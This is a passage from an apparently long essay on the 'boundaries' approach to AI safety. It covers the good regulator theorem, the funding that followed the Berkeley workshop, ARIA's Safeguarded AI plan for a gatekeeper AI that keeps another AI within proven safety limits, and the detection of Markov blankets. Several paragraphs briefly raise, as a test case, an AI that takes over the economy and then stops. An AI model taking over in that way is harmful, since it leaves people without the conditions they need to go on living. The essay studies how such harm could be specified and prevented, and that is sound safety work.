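A belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and every reading s, update(ψ(x), r(x), s) lies inside the belief attached to the agent's next state. The updated belief may be smaller than the attached one, because the agent is allowed to forget. Readings that the belief rules out impose no condition. The heater's belief map is consistent. For example, someone who believes the temperature is 2 and has the heater on expects a reading of 3. After that reading the heater is off, and the belief attached to its new state is {3}.

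The main step of the proof is to show that ψ is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed. Both conditions require that if the agent's current belief allows the environment's current state, its next belief allows the environment's next state.

The observer can also attribute goals to the agent. In state x, the agent's goal is for the environment to be in φ(x), the set of all y for which (x, y) is in G. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if its beliefs are consistent, its belief is nonempty in at least one state, and each belief is contained in the goal for the same state. They prove that an agent is a good regulator with sets G and R if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the beliefs and goals derived from those sets.

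This also describes the failed start. At (on, 3), the heater falsely believes that the temperature is 2, and that belief rules out its next reading, 4. More generally, if R is the largest regulating set, regulation succeeds from exactly those starting points where the belief attributed to the agent is true.

#### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading, so its belief map has a single entry, the whole regulating set. The doorstop "believes" that the world is in one of the states from which the door stays open, and this belief never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. The heater's model is small, but its beliefs change with its state. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects would have a far richer model.

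This is how they deal with the agents that seem to have no model. Every good regulator has one, but it may be as empty as the doorstop's. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model. They say the belief and goal maps are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise", so the theorem needs few assumptions, but an engineer can learn little from it about what is inside a regulator. I think the theorem is best read as an exact translation between two ways of describing the same behaviour.

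They lack a measure of how trivial a model is. In separate work from October 2025, Ruffini quantifies something similar, treating the world and the regulator as computer programs. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world's output, and let M be the number of bits of information that the two programs share. Given the output and a prior that favours short programs, the probability of any particular world–regulator pair is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). For a pair that saves 20 bits but shares only 5, that last factor is 2⁻¹⁵, or about one in 33,000. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description in general, so anyone using the result has to estimate it with a practical compression method.

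### The internal model principle

The same four people had published a related result in March 2025. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from a principle that control theorists developed in the 1970s. It applies, for example, to a motor that has to hold a platform level while regular waves rock it. Once the platform is perfectly level, the motor has no error to react to, but the waves keep coming. The motor can cancel them only by producing the same rhythm, so it must contain something that behaves like the waves.

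Baltieri and colleagues set out four assumptions behind one general version of the principle:

1. An environment, here the waves, runs on its own and disturbs a plant, here the platform. The controller can observe the plant's full state.
2. From every starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller no longer uses its observations.
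4. Each environment state that still occurs goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

A model here is a simplified copy whose state changes in step with the original's. Suppose the waves cycle through phases 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the controller alternates between "even" and "odd". If the controller's state always matches whether the phase is even or odd, it is a model of the waves, although it cannot distinguish phase 0 from phase 2. Baltieri and colleagues show from the first three assumptions that the controller, once settled, models the whole system, itself included. Adding the fourth gives the traditional conclusion that it models the environment alone. They find the fourth assumption hard to motivate and consider the result without it stronger.

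Baltieri and colleagues then invert the model to get beliefs. When the controller is in state "even", an observer can read it as believing that the phase is 0 or 2. They prove that these beliefs update according to a version of Bayesian reasoning that tracks possibilities instead of probabilities. This reasoning is very limited, since the observations never make a difference and two different beliefs never overlap.

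The heater shows why the August theorem applies more widely. With the timing used above, the heater meets the second assumption, because it ends in the two-state loop from every starting point. But it violates the third, because its next state always depends on the latest reading. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many ordinary controllers also violate this assumption, such as one that must keep correcting for noise to hold a system within a margin. The August theorem covers controllers that keep using their readings, and agents that can see only part of their environment. The tradeoff is a more lenient standard of success, since an agent can count as a good regulator even if it succeeds from only a few starting points.

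### How much came from the workshop

The talk, the shared authors, and the forward-closed sets on Libkind's list connect the August theorem to the workshop. Those sets became the core of the 2025 definition of regulation.

But Virgo and colleagues do not mention the workshop in their acknowledgements, where they thank Simon McGregor and Inman Harvey for discussions. The March paper's acknowledgements list only funders. The method of attributing beliefs to a physical system comes from a 2021 work by Virgo and others, which Biehl and Virgo extended in 2023. Virgo and colleagues say the theorem arose partly from an attempt to remove the approximations from a 2019 work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and find out "what it's really saying". So Virgo probably brought much of the idea to Berkeley. The discussions there may have helped to shape the theorem, but it might well exist without them.

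### Conditions for living, and where the agent ends

The theorem helps the boundaries programme with only one side of Miyazono's distinction, because the good set resembles a viability regime, not a membrane. (The artificial-life notion of a viability boundary also goes back to Ashby, in a 1960 book.) To apply the theorem, someone must first divide the world into agent and environment and list the actions and readings that pass between them. Virgo and colleagues leave that choice to the observer, along with the choice of goal and regulating set.

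Suppose someone reaches into the heater at (on, 2) and turns it off. The system is now at (off, 2), and the room cools to 1. Like the workshop's four definitions, the theorem cannot describe the intrusion, but it can be used to judge the result by testing whether the system has left its regulating set, which it has here. One could try the same test on the harder cases from the debate about boundaries, although Virgo and colleagues do not propose this. A successful operation leaves the patient in a state from which life goes on, but people are not in such a state after the AI takes over the economy and then stops.

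Forward-closure would also suit davidad's plan, because an algorithm can check it by confirming that every state in the set leads to a state in the set. For the heater, that takes two checks, but a realistic model of the world would have far too many states to check one by one.

The harder problem is choosing the good set. For a room, two temperatures are enough. For a person, someone has to say which conditions are acceptable, and that comes close to the question about preferences that boundaries were supposed to avoid. Virgo and colleagues mention a possible solution, in which the good set contains all the states in which the system still exists. For a cell, this would make the membrane relevant again, because a cell that has permanently lost its membrane is no longer a cell. They don't develop the idea, and it is difficult to apply to their machines, because an agent in their framework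 keeps the same set of states forever and cannot dissolve unless the modeller adds a state that stands for being dead. Biehl's gliders had raised much the same difficulty.

Virgo and colleagues also suggest ways to do without the observer's choices. One could study every possible division of a system into agent and environment, or score the divisions and prefer those that score higher. Critch's infiltration would be a natural score, since a good division should leak little. But calculating infiltration requires probabilities, and they say that extending their results to systems governed by chance is "not obvious".

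## What became of the safety programme after the workshop

The organisers wrote at the end of their retrospective that they were seeking funding for work on the open problems and considering another workshop alongside a conference that most participants would attend anyway. Miyazono, Baltieri and Fong were also discussing a continuation, though Miyazono did not promise to run it. He wrote that he would be happy if others took over, and admitted that he had said the same before the first two workshops.

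### Where the money and the people went

Some money for further work did appear, left over from Lakin's $40,000 ACX grant. He had first wanted it for empirical projects and promised to return the money if the February workshop produced no interesting ones. Four days before that workshop, Lakin asked Scott Alexander whether any money not spent on projects could go to a second workshop, and Alexander agreed. After the April workshop, Lakin made three smaller grants:

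- Thomas Cederborg received $3,000 in June 2024 for work on roughly "acausal" definitions of autonomy and boundaries, presumably ones that do not depend on what causes what.
- Baltieri received $3,000 in July to travel from Japan to ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment.
- Tushant Jha, who had attended the February workshop, received $4,100 in September for a project that Lakin was not sure he could name.

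These add up to $10,100, so about three-quarters of a fund meant for experiments apparently went to the April workshop. In his final report, Lakin links to the retrospective as the grant's result and gives no outcome for the three smaller grants.

Miyazono had pointed out that holding a workshop next to a conference would be difficult because the category theorists and the artificial-life researchers mostly go to different conferences. Baltieri's trip took only one organiser to a conference. Virgo and Biehl later sat on a panel at a workshop in Kyoto that discussed some of the issues from Berkeley, so the conversation continued among the artificial-life researchers. But as of 1 December 2026, Lakin's collection of his posts on the subject, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, had no announcement or write-up of a third boundaries workshop. Baltieri, Fong and Miyazono could have organised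 something without Lakin, but the collection has no record of it.

### One violation in two models

Miyazono also left a problem for whoever continued the work. He described davidad's new research programme as an attempt to build a "github for science", after the website where programmers keep many separate projects, called repositories. If scientists keep their theories in separate repositories, an AI might have to work with several models of the same person. Miyazono wanted a way to specify a boundary violation in one model and confidently identify the same violation in another.

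For example, suppose a chemical model records the concentration of a toxin in someone's blood on a scale from 0 to 10. A medical model records only whether the person is well, ill or dying. Concentrations from 0 to 3 correspond to "well", 4 to 7 to "ill", and 8 to 10 to "dying".

If a doctor defines the violation as making the person ill or worse, a chemist can translate this exactly, as a concentration of 4 or more. But if the chemist starts by defining it as a concentration of 6 or more, the doctor has no exact translation, because "ill" covers both acceptable concentrations (4 and 5) and forbidden ones (6 and 7). The doctor can either count every illness as a violation, which causes false alarms, or count only dying, which misses some violations.

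More generally, let f map each state of the detailed model to a state of the simpler one. A set of forbidden detailed states has an exact counterpart in the simpler model only if f never maps a forbidden state and an acceptable state to the same simpler state.

Relating two models gets harder when neither is a simplification of the other. A concentration of 6 might come from a poisoner or from chemotherapy the patient agreed to. The medical model may record that consent, but the chemical model can't represent it. Someone could build a larger model that includes both the concentration and the consent, and derive the two smaller ones from it, but doing this for every pair of sciences would lead back towards a monorepo.

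Critch's formula does not solve the problem, because infiltration, its measure of what bypasses the boundary, depends on what each model counts as the surface. Suppose half of all meals contain a tasteless poison. In the chemical model, the surface includes the lining of the gut, which the poison reaches before the blood, so infiltration is zero. In the medical model, the surface might include only the senses, which do not detect the poison. If everyone who eats a poisoned meal is ill at the next step and nobody else is, infiltration is 1 bit for the same poisoning.

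Miyazono liked the problem because it was concrete, but he warned that working on it could "significantly diverge" from Critch's four-part division of the world. The example suggests this could happen because the translation has to preserve the judgement that something bad happened, which a set of forbidden states can express without dividing the world into four parts.

### Harm instead of boundaries

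The programme Miyazono had in mind is Safeguarded AI, which replaced davidad's Open Agency Architecture. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds it. In April 2024 Lakin put the funding at more than $74 million over four years, while ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* (2026) gives £59 million. The two figures match at the April 2024 exchange rate of about $1.25 to the pound.

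davidad published the first version of the programme's thesis in February 2024, the same month as his dialogue with Lakin about boundaries. The plan in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) is to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps another AI within agreed limits. As in the earlier plan, people and AI systems would together write a world model and a safety specification. An AI would then search for a proof that the system meets the specification, and a much simpler program would check the proof.

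The thesis gives an example of a specification, which in slightly simplified notation is:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

Suppose the unknown facts about the world could turn out in a million equally likely ways. In 250 of them, someone comes to harm when the AI acts. In 180 of those 250, everyone harmed would have been harmed anyway. In the other 70, the AI's action harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed, which is few enough for the AI to pass. With 120 such cases it would fail, even if it saved thousands of lives in the others, because rescues do not offset harms in the formula.

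Like the test for piercing a boundary that davidad had proposed in the comments on Lakin's post, this specification does not count withholding a cure against the AI, since the patient would have died anyway. davidad thought that destroying a person's food almost surely does not pierce a boundary, but the specification counts it, because the person starves as a result of what the AI did, which is harm on any ordinary definition. It also counts the case of the AI that takes over the economy and then stops, provided the world model predicts far enough ahead. Harm therefore covers the cases for which davidad had needed to add positive goals to a list of boundary violations.

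The drawback is that someone must define "Harmed", which the thesis leaves to whoever writes the specification. Boundaries could supply part of the definition, and davidad had told Lakin that formalising an injunction against harm was one of his goals for them. But the thesis neither cites Critch nor uses his definition. In a related position paper from May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also use harm as their main example of a safety specification. They concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and point to existing proposals by philosophers and computer scientists.

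ARIA's first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), published on 11 April, uses the word "boundaries", but with a different meaning. It lists features that a shared modelling language should have, including the ability to combine systems that exist side by side, with specified "interfaces" or "boundaries" on which they must agree. These are close to the interfaces in Libkind's four definitions. They concern how to fit models together, and could surround a power station or a person.

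The closest connection between the call and the workshop is mathematical. ARIA invited proposals using categorical systems theory, the field behind Libkind's definitions, and the thesis cites a draft book on it by David Jaz Myers. ARIA also recognised the difficulty that had slowed the workshop, describing the division of mathematical modelling into groups unfamiliar with one another's concepts as "part of the problem to be solved". It responded with a much larger effort than the four-day workshop in Berkeley, offering up to £3.5 million for the first year across 10 to 16 awards and planning to appoint one lead author later to write a single definition of the languages.

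The call also asks for ways to state and verify relationships between models, which would help with part of Miyazono's problem. One such relationship is sound abstraction, in which a simple model allows everything the detailed model can do, and possibly more. If the medical model is a sound abstraction of the chemical one and never reaches "dying", then the chemical model never reaches a concentration of 8 or more. A proof of safety in the simple model carries over to the detailed one. But the simple model may reach "dying" by a path that the chemistry rules out, so a danger found in the simple model may not be real.

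### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA originally wanted to use these tools to make AI safe for physical systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. It planned to pay a team to train AI systems that could use the tools, but cancelled this part shortly before applications closed. In November 2025 davidad explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the mathematical tools.

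ARIA then changed the programme's applications too, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems and making cybersecurity the main focus. It later committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. davidad became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, succeeded him as programme director.

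In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which gives the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date. The original plan aimed to persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on this less likely, and emphasises making society more resilient.

The new thesis still suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. It uses "boundary" only in ordinary ways, as in the boundary between hardware and software. It also includes a call for research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks when their preferences conflict, which is the question that boundaries were supposed to avoid. It mentions bargaining as one method. Critch had argued that bargaining needs boundaries to give each side a stable fallback, so his theory might still be useful here, but Ammann does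 not refer to it.

When davidad explained the change of direction in 2025, his leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall. Firewalls are one of Critch's original examples of a boundary, but davidad's reasons were practical, since power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that used to travel on dedicated wires. A firewall is also much easier to specify than a person's boundary, because its engineers can list the traffic that may pass, whereas nobody has a complete list of the legitimate ways to influence a person.

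The workshop and the programme still share people. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Myers and Matteo Capucci, one of the four people behind the 2025 regulator theorem. It is about how to combine guarantees about the parts of a system into a guarantee about the whole. ARIA would want this even without a theory of boundaries, so the paper's place on the list is weak evidence that the workshop influenced the programme.

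### Later writing on boundaries

Lakin returned to the subject in October 2024 with *What is autonomy?*, which defines autonomy as "not having your insides controlled by your outsides". He accepts that complete autonomy is impossible and treats it as a limit an agent can approach. His example is again a bacterium, which stays autonomous only while its membrane holds. Autonomy in this sense is close to what Garrabrant had called free will. The post is the newest in his collection, which suggests that he has stopped writing about boundaries for AI safety, or at least now does so elsewhere.

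What Critch and Garrabrant did with the idea after the workshop is harder to trace. Lakin created a page of posts about boundaries on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. In 2025 its first fifteen entries included four by Critch and two that Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote, all from before the workshop. The only one of the fifteen newer than the workshop was Jan Kulveit's post on agents made up of other agents. Critch and Garrabrant may have developed the idea in work the page didn't list, but the discussion Lakin had gathered in 2023 had clearly slowed.

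### Finding a boundary that moves

Research on Markov blankets continued elsewhere. Jeff Beck, a neuroscientist who attended the February 2024 workshop, worked with Maxwell Ramstead on how to find the boundaries in a given world, a problem that Critch's definition leaves open. Their 2025 paper, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, starts from the free energy principle, Karl Friston's framework for describing things that persist. They observe that most work in this tradition assumes that a blanket exists and that someone has already specified where it is. This work also usually treats the blanket as fixed, which gives the false impression that flames and living creatures cannot have one.

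They divide a system into internal variables z, boundary variables b and external variables s. Each group changes over time according to its own rule, plus independent noise:

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

Neither z nor s appears in the other's rule, so b is a Markov blanket, though one defined over whole histories instead of single moments.

The algorithm labels each of the system's many small components at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary, or in the environment, without being given the groups in advance. At the same time, it infers a few large-scale variables that summarise how the object behaves. It favours divisions that make the whole system simple to describe. Because the labels can change, an object can move through a medium or exchange matter with its surroundings. As a flame travels along a fuse, for instance,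 each piece of the fuse stays in place but its label changes. In simple numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell, a Newton's cradle and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos.

This partly meets the need, illustrated by Biehl's gliders, for a boundary identified from a history rather than a snapshot. The method also estimates the labels from data, whereas Critch takes the division into four parts as given.

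For safety, though, it has two weaknesses. The first is how it decides whether two objects are of the same type. Beck and Ramstead call two objects strongly equivalent if their boundaries behave the same way over time, whatever is inside, and weakly equivalent if only the long-run statistics match. For example, two lamps that are each on half the time are weakly equivalent even if one switches every minute and the other every hour. By the stronger standard, a person and a puppet with exactly the same outward behaviour would be the same type of object. That is useful in physics, but davidad wanted to protect what is inside the boundary.

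The other weakness is that the labels can change. If a knife enters someone's body, the outside touches what used to be the inside. An algorithm that is allowed to relabel the parts could treat the wound as new boundary, and the equations would then hold again without the algorithm recording a violation. To detect the stabbing, someone would have to compare the new boundary with the old one and decide which changes are legitimate, since growing and healing also change a boundary. Beck and Ramstead themselves write that a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system in two, "and nothing else".

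Beck's attendance in February 2024 is the only documented tie between this work and the workshops. In their acknowledgements, Beck and Ramstead thank only Friston, whose framework they were extending.
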